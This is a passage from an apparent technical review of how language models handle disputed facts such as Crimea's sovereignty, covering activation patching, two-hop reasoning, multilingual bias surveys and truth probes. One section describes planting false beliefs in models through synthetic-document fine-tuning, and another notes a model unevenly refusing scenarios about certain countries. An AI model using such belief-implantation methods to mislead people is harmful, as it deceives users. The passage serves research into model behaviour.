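Success fell in every model when Pham and colleagues switched from invented people to real facts, and it fell by more than half in OPT-2.7B. They attribute the drop mainly to pretraining, the initial training on general text, which had already exposed the models to the real claims in unknown amounts and combinations.

The same problem can affect the twins. A twin trained on nothing about Cavalli's second university has no such conflict, but a DynamicQA twin might. The researchers could leave out the contradictory passages they had added, but not anything already in the base model's pretraining data. If that data included both claims, the twin's activations would be a less reliable source of the first one.

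The researchers also scored the two sets differently. For invented people, they compared only the first token of the answer, which was unique to each university or employer. For DynamicQA, they compared the full name that the model wrote. A patch that changed the first token but not the rest of the name would count as a success for invented people and a failure for DynamicQA, so the scoring may explain part of the fall.

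Near-ties may also matter. Training on equal numbers of biographies probably left many of the answers almost equally likely, so a small effect is enough to change them. For a real question, pretraining may have made one answer much more likely than the others. The reliance score would still detect effects too small to change that answer.

DynamicQA can't show how well the test would work on disputed facts specifically, because its results combine them with changing facts and with well-established facts set against false ones. The researchers made each conflict by replacing the fact in a passage with an alternative from the dataset, then training on both versions.

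A layer chosen using invented facts can also work less well on real ones. In Qwen3-4B, patching worked best at layer 35 for invented people, but patching there changed only 14.6% of the DynamicQA answers, compared with 27.4% at layer 33. A tester who used invented facts to choose the layer for a question about Crimea might miss about half of the effect.

### Smaller interventions

Each attention layer in these models has 25 to 32 heads, which work separately and often do different things. For each answer, Pham and colleagues ranked the heads by how much they raised that answer's score and intervened on only the top 30. The ranges below cover the four models.

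| Intervention | Invented people | DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the second answer's heads from the twin | 68–98% | 35–61% |
| Switch off the second answer's heads | 43–65% | 33–52% |
| Switch off only those that don't also support the first answer | 67–99% | 20–51% |
| Amplify the first answer's heads fivefold | 84–99% | 48–78% |

Of these, switching heads off is the most similar to removing a claim in the Crimea test. In the experiments on invented people, it worked better when the researchers left on the heads that supported both answers. If a head helps the model produce both "Ukopnwm" and "Ohfgrgr", switching it off also weakens the answer that is supposed to replace the other. The Crimea test has the same problem because the vectors for "Russia" and "Ukraine" overlap.

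Sparing the shared heads didn't help on real facts, and in Qwen3-4B the success rate fell from 33% to 20%. Setting the shared heads aside left an average of 5 to 11 specialised heads per question in DynamicQA, compared with 7 to 14 for invented people. Rival claims about real things seem to share more of the model's components, which would make it harder to remove one claim without affecting the other. As a control, the researchers also patched randomly chosen heads on DynamicQA, which worked consistently less well than patching the selected ones.

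GPT-2 XL looks worse than the other models partly because 30 heads is a small share of its 1,200, while Llama-3.2-1B has only 512. When the researchers intervened on a growing percentage of heads instead of a fixed number, success in both models rose steeply until about 5% of heads were included and then levelled off.

They also looked for a shared conflict circuit, a set of heads that a model would use whenever its facts clash. They chose as candidates the heads that ranked near the top for at least half of the invented people. GPT-2 XL had only five such heads, and patching them changed 4.7% of answers. Qwen3-4B had 24, and patching them changed 51.5%, far below the 92.1% that the researchers got by choosing heads separately for each person. On DynamicQA, patching the candidates changed between 2.8% and 29.3% of answers.

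Pham and colleagues conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve the competing claims and that the stronger signal determines the answer. They acknowledge that their search was coarse and could have missed a shared circuit. If they are right, a tester can't look for a general sign of conflict in the model and has to measure each candidate claim for each question.

### When the conflict appears

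The researchers also measured how confident the models were at each layer. They applied the logit lens and calculated the entropy of the resulting probabilities, which is 0 when all the probability is on one token and rises as it spreads. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell together in the model trained on both versions and its twin until layer 40 of 48. After that, it continued towards 0 in the twin but rose towards 1 in the model trained on both versions. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even choice between two answers. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

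Pham and colleagues suggest that a model settles on an answer early and encounters the conflicting fact only in its last layers, but their evidence for this is somewhat indirect. The logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, so it could miss a conflict there. They patched only at the last token before the answer, so they would not have found a conflict at the position of Cavalli's name. They also intervened only on attention, although earlier research has linked the recall of facts to the MLP, the other main part of each layer.

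The biggest limitation for the present question is that these experiments used only one-hop questions. The disputed claim is that Cavalli went to Ukopnwm, and the answer is also "Ukopnwm". A patch near the end of the model might change which claim the model retrieves, or it might just insert the word the model is about to produce, and a one-hop test can't distinguish the two. In the Crimea question, the disputed claim is about a country and the answer is a mountain, so the claim and the answer are easier to tell apart.

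We can therefore only infer how late conflict would affect a two-hop question. The results of Biran and colleagues suggest that models identify the bridge in their earlier layers, which leaves the later ones for the second hop. If "Russia" and "Ukraine" began to compete only in the last sixth of a model, the layers that look up the highest mountain would probably have already read a country. The competition visible near the output might not reflect what the second hop reads.

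A model could then give weight to both countries when asked directly who owns Crimea, yet rely only on Russia when the question is about a mountain. The middle layers may also represent both countries in a form that the logit lens can't read, and the second hop may draw on both. Either way, a tester shouldn't predict the result of a two-hop test from the conflict in a direct answer, and should intervene in the middle layers as well as the late ones.

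### Planting both facts doesn't work

The researchers could extend the invented biographies by one hop by adding that the University of Ukopnwm is in one invented city and the University of Ohfgrgr is in another, then asking for the city where Cavalli studied. Earlier experiments suggest that this test would fail even without a contradiction.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 married couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers trained four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on text that stated each fact separately, in 30 different wordings. For 450 couples, the training also included questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" as examples of how to chain the facts. The researchers used the other 243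 couples for testing.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, all four models scored no better than chance. In Llama and Qwen, where the researchers could measure the probability of any answer, the right city was hardly more likely than a city taken from a different question.

Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama. They trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would store the facts in the order it needed them. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the spouse at layer 10. Neither helped. The model learned to represent the spouses in the training questions but did not do so for new couples.

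They hypothesize that the model learns "Hay" in two incompatible forms, as an output when it learns about the marriage and as an input when it learns about the birthplace. A two-hop question requires the representation that leads to the output "Hay" to work as an input for the next lookup, and training on separate facts may never have taught the model to use it that way. If so, this is another reason not to assume that the second hop uses the country that is readable near the output.

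Llama scored above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, but it could have learned a shortcut from Russ to Showing. It also scored above chance when the prompt contained both facts, so that it didn't have to recall either. Even chaining facts given in the prompt seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt with three people's birth years, three statements that somebody was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. No model with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The four models that Pham and colleagues used all have fewer than 8 billion parameters. A two-hop version of their experiment might therefore fail because the models can't chain facts, regardless of how they handle contradictions.

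### Plant the disputed hop and keep the other one natural

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when they invented only the first hop. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. The model could have learned from ordinary text that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the intermediate answer.

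If chaining never failed, the expected rate would be about 0.99 × 0.65 = 64%. The model's actual rate was a little under a third of that. But no training document linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, so a shortcut is very unlikely. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) reports a similar result. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", models could answer that people in his city speak Japanese.

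Balesni and colleagues say that models can combine two facts if at least one is natural, but their experiment supports this only when the first hop is invented and the second is natural. Studies of transformers trained on artificial facts suggest that the reverse order might not work. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an eight-layer model learned some facts only on their own and others also as parts of two-hop chains. It could later use a fact learned only on its own as the first hop of a new chain, but never as the second.

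The researchers trace this to what the upper layers have learned to do. When the model answers a simple question about where Hay was born, its lower layers can retrieve the city, and the upper layers only need to pass it to the output. For a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the city from an internal representation of Hay, a step the simple question never required. When the researchers trained the upper layers further on this task, performance on the failing questions improved substantially.

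*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Its models failed on questions when the second-hop fact had never appeared in that position during training, even if it had appeared as a first hop. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that facts learned from one-hop questions were unusable as either hop unless they had also appeared in that position during training. This conflicts with the results for Hassan-Virtanen and John Doe, which came from models with ordinary pretraining. Those models are closer to the ones a tester would want to examine, so their results probably deserve more weight here.

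Experiments should train the model on invented, contradictory facts for the first hop and use real facts for the second. For a territorial dispute, the place would be invented, but the countries and mountains would be real. This design also suits the reliance test, which requires the disputing parties to agree on the second hop.

But knowing the second fact may not be enough. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use to infer something new, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. In one example, the researchers taught a model to link Paris with the word "crab" and checked whether it extended the link to Munich. The ease with which a simple linear readout could recover a fact before this training was a better predictor of such inferences than the model's ability to recall the fact. The task differs from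 a two-hop question, but the result suggests that a model may correctly name Canada's highest mountain and still not use that fact in a chain. The tester should therefore check the chain itself on undisputed places.

### Getting a model to use a planted claim

A model that repeats a planted claim might not use it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) examined this with 24 false facts, most of them planted in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating the bakery's maintenance budget.

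The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact in a model: putting a persuasive instruction at the start of the prompt, editing the model's stored associations directly, and synthetic document fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as established, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Both the instruction and the fine-tuning led the model to use the claim in related tasks, while direct editing mostly failed.

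Models given only the instruction often abandoned the claim when the researchers told them to reason from first principles or had another model argue against it. Models trained on the documents usually kept the claim, unless it was absurd. A model can therefore use a claim in its reasoning without keeping it when challenged, and a reliance test measures only whether the model uses it.

One of the absurd claims was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The trained model used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. A model could likewise rely on a claim about Crimea when solving problems but call it false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

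Slocum and colleagues let the model write out its answers, so they can't show that it used a planted claim in hidden reasoning. They also didn't intervene on its activations to test whether the claim caused the answer. Another language model judged which version of the fact each response matched, and they excluded ambiguous responses, which could be the most informative kind for a disputed fact.

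These experiments planted only one side of each disagreement. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) gives an idea of what happens to the other side. It trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on replacements such as Paris for the capital of Germany. Across ten test wordings, the model gave both the old and the new answer for 37.2% of the facts it had known, only the new answer for 29.1%, only the old one for 12.2%, and neither for 21.4%. A tester who tried only one wording could therefore have reported either claim for more than a third of the facts.

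An easier way to plant claims is to train a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that this works better than an ordinary instruction but fails when a user pushes back. The method would not suit the reliance test anyway, because the first hop would be written in the prompt instead of hidden.

Training a model on political content can also affect its answers on other subjects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The training had less effect as questions moved further from the original topics, but it still influenced results on a separate test of gender bias. If the documents used to teach a model a territorial claim also praise one government, they may change the model's general stance as well.

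The documents for the two sides of an invented dispute should also be of the same kinds and quality, or the test may measure a preference for well-written text. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured claims from formal text with few spelling mistakes. Slocum and colleagues found that their generated documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, and suspected that a probe was using this to tell planted facts from real ones.

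### An invented border dispute

A tester could use these results to check the reliance test before applying it to Crimea. No published study appears to have done so.

The tester would invent many places, such as an island called Orvenna. Some documents would put Orvenna in Canada and others would put it in Japan. None would mention a mountain, which rules out the direct associations that make Crimea difficult. The tester would then train one copy of a model on the Canadian documents, one on the Japanese documents and one on both. The original model, without this training, would show which country the name suggests by itself. The tester would ask all four to complete the sentence "The highest mountain in the country that Orvenna belongs to is".

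The tester can use a place if, of the versions trained on one claim, the Canadian version answers "Mount Logan" and the Japanese version answers "Mount Fuji". This requirement could exclude most places. If each version succeeded 20% of the time, as in the experiment with programming languages, and the successes were independent, only 4% of places would pass, or 40 out of 1,000. The real number would probably be higher, since a model that can chain one place to Canada's highest mountain is more likely to manage it for another.

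These versions also improve the calibration. Earlier, the tester had to compare Crimea with settled places like Kazan and assume that the model processes them in similar ways. Here, the comparison can use the same place:

R(Canada, trained on both) / R(Canada, trained on Canada only) ≈ P(Canada | Orvenna)

R is the reliance score. In an example with invented numbers, removing "Canada" lowers the probability of "Mount Logan" by 0.30 in the version trained only on Canada and by 0.12 in the version trained on both, so the estimate is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. The tester can compare this with the share of documents that put Orvenna in Canada and the probability of "Canada" when the question asks for the country directly.

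This would also test the inference about late conflict. Suppose the direct answers give each country a probability of about 0.5 for most places. If the estimates from the two-hop questions are also near 0.5 for each place, the second hop is probably drawing on both claims. If they are close to 0 for some places and close to 1 for others, the model has usually settled on one country before the second hop uses it. Averaging over places would hide this difference, as averaging over different wordings of one question would, so the tester has to look at each place individually.

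An even split is not very realistic, because one side of a real dispute has often published much more than the other. The results on DynamicQA also suggest that claims from pretraining are harder to change than newly planted ones. The tester could train further versions with four Canadian documents for every Japanese one, then the reverse, and check whether the reliance scores change with the ratio.

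## What models answer when asked about real disputes

Tests on invented islands can show whether the reliance test works, but not how models handle real disputes such as Crimea or Kashmir. Most of the evidence on real disputes comes from surveys, in which researchers ask a model questions and categorize its answers. Surveys take far fewer resources than causal tests. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that methods for tracing a prediction to the knowledge behind it are resource-intensive and need access to all of a model's parameters. A survey needs only a way to ask questions, so it can also cover closed commercial models. But it records the claim a model states, which may not be the claim it uses when a question involves the dispute only indirectly, such as a question about a mountain.

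### Counting agreement instead of correct answers

Li and colleagues turned their 251 disputed territories into a set of multiple-choice questions called BorderLines. One question, for example, is whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They asked each question in English and in every claimant's language, which made 726 questions in 49 languages. They tested GPT-4 and several smaller models, all now old.

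Their basic measure, concurrence, is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. They used it for three scores:

- factual recall, which compares the model's English answer with the territory's controller
- geopolitical bias, which compares how often the model names the controller in different languages
- consistency, which compares the model's answers in different languages with each other.

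The bias score is

bias = (*C* − *N*) / *N*

where *C* is how often the model names the controller when the question is in the controller's language, and *N* is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. For GPT-4, *C* was 76.9% and *N* was 63.2%, a bias of about 22%. For the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, they were 71.6% and 36.9%, a bias of 94%.

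Only the consistency score doesn't use a reference answer, so a model that names Morocco in every language gets the same score as one that always names Spain. The other scores use the controller listed in English Wikipedia as the correct answer. A model that answers "Morocco" in English therefore loses points for factual recall, although the Moroccan government would call the answer correct. The paper also describes models with low recall scores as less knowledgeable, but a low score may only mean that the model interpreted "a territory of" as legal title instead of control. The bias formula fails for a model that always names Morocco, because *C* and *N* are then both 0.

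GPT-4's answers on Crimea depended on the language. It answered "Russia" in Russian, adding that Ukraine's claim is internationally recognized, and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, adding that the annexation was illegal. When Li and colleagues had it begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper", it chose Ukraine in both languages. When they had it first consider the population's religion and language, it answered "Ukraine" in Russian and "Russia" in Ukrainian.

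Across the whole dataset, the peacekeeper wording cut GPT-4's bias from 21.6% to 10.2%. But for territories without a single controller, it lowered consistency from 65.6 to 56.3. The wording made the model name the controller listed on Wikipedia more often when asked in other claimants' languages, which isn't the same as making it neutral.

### Finding disputes in Wikipedia's edit history

BorderLines starts from a list of known disputes, whereas Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, looked for disputes in Wikipedia's edit histories. They searched the histories of articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial for reverted edits, where one editor changes the text and the next edit restores it. If the two versions differed by a single replacement, they kept both words as rival answers.

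Editors also revert vandalism and bad style, so the researchers removed edits by anonymous users and pairs of words with nearly the same meaning. A language model then wrote a question for each remaining pair. Two people checked every question, and a third settled disagreements, which left 694 questions.

The checkers could look up the facts but still often disagreed about which questions were usable. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers often treat about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

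Reverted edits are useful for finding possible disputes, but they are weak evidence that a dispute exists. A revert shows that two editors wanted different words, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the facts. The paper's example of question generation uses a sentence about a cheap KFC snack, with "burger" as the answer. The dataset's rules also allowed pairs such as "Danish" and "Scandinavian", which can both be true of the same person. The method can also miss serious disputes. If editors agree to write that two countries claim an island, the article may be stable for years while the countries remain in conflict. Before using a pair from this dataset as candidate claims, a tester would have to identify parties who hold each claim.

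Marjanović and colleagues wanted to know whether models are internally conflicted about such facts. They measured this by semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that two ways of naming James Cameron would count as one answer. With *V* groups, the score for a question *x* is

SE(*x*) ≈ −(1/*V*) Σ log *p*(*g* | *x*)

where *p*(*g* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the answers in group *g*. The idea is that a model with several competing answers should score higher than one with a settled answer.

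They also gave each model a passage containing one of the answers and counted how often it switched to that answer. The table compares the disputed facts with 2,500 facts that nobody had edited on Wikidata.

| Model | Entropy, unedited facts | Entropy, disputed facts | Switched, unedited facts | Switched, disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 17.7 | 19.0 | 78.4% | 63.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 12.4 | 70.5% | 62.5% |
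| Qwen2 7B | 10.4 | 10.4 | 61.5% | 59.5% |

All three models switched less often on disputed facts, though in Qwen2 the difference was only two percentage points. The researchers conclude that facts with internal conflict are harder to change with context. That may be true, but most of the unedited facts used for comparison concern obscure subjects, and without a passage the models answered only 9–13% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know an answer is probably more likely to accept the one in the passage. For facts that change over time, the researchers found that the number of edits predicted resistance better than popularity did, but they didn't report the same analysis for disputed facts.

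Entropy was a less reliable sign. It was higher for disputed facts in two models but not in Qwen2, and the researchers doubt that it measures only internal conflict. A model can also give ten different answers because it is guessing, so high entropy on the Crimea question would not show that the model had learned both countries' claims.

### How much the language changes the answer

More recent surveys confirm that models often state different claims in different languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Crimea, Kashmir and the Kuril Islands. It asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. It then repeated the questions with arguments for the opposing side, with arguments for both sides, with the framing reversed, and in local languages. The study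 collected 3,117 responses.

For seven issues between countries with different languages, the study compared the models' answers in both languages. The answer changed sides in 36.7% of cases, which would be 18 of the 49 pairings of an issue with one of the seven models that could handle the translations. For instance, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

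Some of this difference may come from the translations. The researchers asked which side was justified in the war that began in 2022. The Ukrainian version they print has the same meaning, but the Russian version has no word for "justified" and roughly means "which side came out in the conflict". A model could answer these two questions differently without being inconsistent. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by translating the sentence and the place names separately, but they note that this can produce grammatical errors in languages where nouns change their endings, as they do in Russian and Ukrainian.

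In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) took more care with translation. He wrote ten prompts about Taiwan directly in Chinese, prepared English equivalents and had two bilingual researchers check them by translating back. He gave the prompts to 17 models in February 2026. The Chinese prompts were in Traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan. Ko suspects that the Simplified characters used in mainland China might draw more answers that favour Beijing, but he didn't test this.

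Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between Chinese and English, but his table of results shows only 12. The other five received the same mark in both languages on every prompt. Fifteen is the number of models that fell short of full marks in at least one language. It includes Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1, which scored 0 out of 10 in both languages and were therefore consistent by his measure.

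Most of the differences were also small. For example, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 8 in Chinese and 10 in English. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, with 5 in Chinese and 1 in English, and this was the only statistically significant difference in Ko's test (p = 0.046). That result is fragile because it depends on four prompts. If each prompt were equally likely to favour either language, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time, so an exact version of the test gives p = 0.125.

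### How much the wording changes it

A model can also contradict itself within one language. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, studied four East Asian disputes: the islets of Dokdo or Takeshima, the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, the historical legacy of the kingdom of Goguryeo, and Japan's wartime sexual slavery of Korean women. They put 64 questions to five models, asking about each dispute in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English and in four formats: an open question, a request to judge as a historian, a true-or-false question, and a choice between countries. People then labeled each answer by the side it took.

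Bllossom, a Korean model, assigned Goguryeo's legacy to Korea when asked in Korean either to judge as a historian or to choose a country. Its answer to the true-or-false version, also in Korean, favored China. The English version of that question asks whether it is true that the legacy belongs to China, so a model that tends to answer "true" would favor China whatever it had learned about Goguryeo.

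Whether Bllossom took a position also depended on the question format. It stayed neutral or gave an irrelevant response to 12 of the 16 open questions, but when it had to choose between two countries, it chose one all 16 times. A survey therefore needs both formats to show how often the model avoids taking sides and which side it takes when it has to choose.

Majority votes can hide this kind of variation. Alali and colleagues report that eight of their nine models sided with India on Kashmir, but seven of those eight gave the opposite answer to at least one of the three wordings. Answers to "Who owns Crimea?" were steadier. Eight models chose Ukraine, and only Gemini gave a different answer to one of the wordings. Mistral 7B chose Russia. When the researchers added both sides' arguments, however, they asked who *should* own Crimea, so a changed answer could reflect a judgement about what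 ought to happen rather than a different claim about who owns it.

### Differences between developers

Alali and colleagues found that DeepSeek's answers matched the Chinese government's position on all five questions about China's conduct and territorial claims. Most of the other models gave the opposite answers, though Mistral and Gemini also gave answers supporting China's rule over Tibet. This suggests that a developer's country affects its model's answers, but DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in the survey, so its answers could equally reflect something particular to that company.

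Kim and Kim's results are similarly mixed. Excluding the open questions, Bllossom supported Korea in 29 of its 36 answers on the three disputes involving Korea, including most of its answers in languages other than Korean. Rakuten's Japanese model had no clear preference for Japan. Qwen1.5, from China, gave Goguryeo to China when asked in Korean or Chinese but mostly to Korea when asked in Japanese, so its answers did not simply follow the developer's country or the language of the question.

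Ko found that three Chinese models scored lower in English than in Chinese, and suggested that their developers may have trained them to promote Beijing's position abroad. He calls this explanation speculative. For two of the three, the scores differed by only one prompt, and a fourth Chinese model, MiniMax M2, scored slightly higher in English.

Developers are easier to compare when the prompts differ only in the countries they name. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law in an act against another. They then swapped the countries and kept everything else the same, including the year and the invented place names. Seven open-weight models had to classify the act, rate its severity, and defend each country in turn. The study covers 5,600 pairs of prompts, all in English. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored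 from 0 to 15 how differently each model had treated the two countries.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues measured how much of the score was unrelated to politics. They included control pairs of fictional countries and of countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. In another control, they kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening sentence, which alone produced substantial differences. Exchanging the countries increased these differences by 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.57 points for the control pairs.

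Both of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were more uneven when one of the countries was China than in other disputes, by 1.63 and 2.43 points. The third Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.7, didn't show this pattern, so having a Chinese developer doesn't guarantee it. Much of the smaller Qwen model's unevenness came from rejecting the scenario as false for only one of the two countries, which it did in 22.3% of pairs. It may have been trained to be cautious about certain countries, or it may have found one version less plausible.

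### Whose position each survey treats as right

| Survey | Items | Languages | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 251 territories | 49 | Naming English Wikipedia's controller, or, for consistency, naming the same country in every language |
| Marjanović and colleagues | 694 disputed questions | English | Giving the answer in the passage supplied |
| Ko | 10 prompts about Taiwan | Traditional Chinese and English | Acknowledging Taiwan's sovereignty |
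| Kim and Kim | 4 disputes, 4 formats | Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English | No answer does: labels record which side it takes |
| Alali and colleagues | 24 issues | English, and local languages for 18 issues | No answer does: labels record its stance |
| Abboud and colleagues | 61 scenarios, 32 pairs of countries | English | Treating both countries alike |

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, states his standard openly. A response passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and avoids phrases such as "province of China". A response also fails if the model declines to discuss the subject. Reversing the marks would therefore not show how often models support Beijing's position, because refusals would count as support. The reliance test needs to record refusals separately from claims that Taiwan is part of China.

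Labelling answers by side solves that problem, and both governments could accept the labels, but the questions can still be unfair, as the true-or-false item on Goguryeo shows. Equal treatment is a useful standard for legal scenarios in which the countries' identities shouldn't matter, but not for questions of sovereignty. For example, Canada has no claim to Crimea, so it isn't unfair if a model never assigns Crimea to Canada.

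### Asking the direct and the two-hop question

These surveys show that the claim a model states can depend on the language, the wording and perhaps the developer. They don't measure which claim a model uses to reach a further answer. The eight models that answered "Ukraine" when asked who owns Crimea in Alali and colleagues' survey might still complete the mountain question with "Elbrus", the highest mountain in Russia.

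The easiest way to look for this is to ask both questions and compare the answers. A tester would have the model complete "The country that Crimea belongs to is" and, in a separate conversation, "The highest mountain in the country that Crimea belongs to is". Both prompts should describe the country in the same words, and the tester would ask for the answer without written steps. Native speakers would write the same pairs in Russian and Ukrainian, using perhaps twenty wordings in each language.

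The number of matching pairs needs some care, because two unrelated answers will sometimes match by chance. If a share *p* of the direct answers name Ukraine and a share *q* of the two-hop answers imply it, the number of matches expected among *n* pairs of unrelated answers is

*n* × [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

The following numbers are invented, and for simplicity they assume that the model always gives one of the two countries or mountains.

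| Language | Direct answers: Ukraine / Russia | Two-hop answers: Hoverla / Elbrus | Matches out of 20 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 18 | 10 |
| English | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 20 / 0 | 19 / 1 | 19 | 19 |

In Russian, a wording that leads the model to name a country usually also leads it to name that country's mountain, as one would expect if both answers drew on the same claim. In English, the model's direct answer is nearly always that Crimea belongs to Ukraine, but the model names Russia's mountain half the time. The Ukrainian row has the most matches but provides little evidence about whether the answers are connected, because the direct answer never varies.

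The tester should run the same comparison on undisputed places, such as Kazan and Poltava, because models sometimes fail to chain two facts even when neither is in dispute. GPT-4o failed on about 15% of the country questions in the experiment by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, so a mismatch rate of 15% on Crimea would be unremarkable for that model. Asking the direct question twice in different words also helps, for the same reason that Abboud and colleagues reworded their opening sentence. If the answers to the two direct questions differ as often as the answers to the direct and two-hop questions do, the extra hop isn't causing the mismatch.

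### What a mismatch could mean

Suppose a model says Crimea belongs to Ukraine but names Elbrus, which is in Russia, as the highest mountain in Crimea's country, and it answers similar questions about undisputed places correctly. It may have associated Crimea directly with Elbrus without using a country at all. The tester can check this by asking who composed the national anthem of Crimea's country. If the model answers Verbytsky, who composed Ukraine's, the two answers imply different countries, and a direct association with Elbrus becomes more likely. If it answers Alexandrov, who composed Russia's, the model would need direct associations with both the mountain and the composer to have skipped the country, which is less plausible.

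The model may also retrieve a different fact for each question. It might retrieve a fact about legal title when asked which country Crimea belongs to, but one about who administers the land when asked about mountains in the country Crimea belongs to. The tester can replace "belongs to" in both prompts, first with "is administered by" and then with "legally belongs to". If the two answers now agree under each wording, the model was probably interpreting "belongs to" differently in the two original prompts.

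A third possibility is that developers trained the model to be careful with the direct question. The training that chat models get after pretraining can teach a standard reply about Crimea without affecting answers to geography questions. Such training can change direct answers a lot. In Li and colleagues' survey, the original BLOOM 7.1B had a bias score of 94%, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 37%, even though that training wasn't specifically about political caution. If the developer has released a version from before this later training, the tester can compare the two. If the direct answer differs between them but the answer about the mountain doesn't, caution is a good explanation.

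Caution can also come from outside the model. Ko received error messages instead of answers to several of his prompts to Qwen3 Max, and attributes them to a filter on the server. If such a filter blocks the direct question but the model answers the mountain question, the difference is not evidence about the model's activations.

Matching answers are ambiguous too. A model can answer that Crimea belongs to Ukraine and name Hoverla because Crimea and Hoverla appear together in Ukrainian schoolbooks. The tester has to run the reliance test to find out whether the model used Ukraine to find the mountain. If a model answers "Ukraine" but names Elbrus, and the test shows that "Elbrus" depended on Russia, the model used Russia for the mountain despite its direct answer. The tester can then remove "Russia" while the model answers the direct question, to see whether Russia contributed there as well.

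## Reading a model's verdict on a disputed claim from its activations

A chat model that has learned a cautious reply about Crimea may give that reply regardless of how it handles Crimea in other questions. Researchers have tried to avoid relying on replies by using truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. A tester could give the model "Crimea belongs to Ukraine" and "Crimea belongs to Russia" and compare the probe's outputs, even if the model refuses to say which country Crimea belongs to. But most truth probes are trained on statements already labeled true or false.

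### Where a truth probe gets its verdicts

In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues gave two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, questions paired with right and wrong answers and saved the final activation for each pair. They used logistic regression to fit a probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On a set of factual claims written by volunteers and paid workers, the probe for GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 50.4% of the time. On yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, the gap was less than one percentage point.

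A simpler kind of probe takes the average activation for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones:

θ = mean(true) − mean(false)

The probe scores a new statement by how far the statement's activation *h* points along θ. A function σ converts that to a score between 0 and 1, p = σ(θ · *h*). θ depends entirely on how the tester sorted statements into two piles. If the "true" pile includes fifty statements that place Crimean towns in Ukraine, a high score for "Crimea belongs to Ukraine" partly repeats the tester's own verdict.

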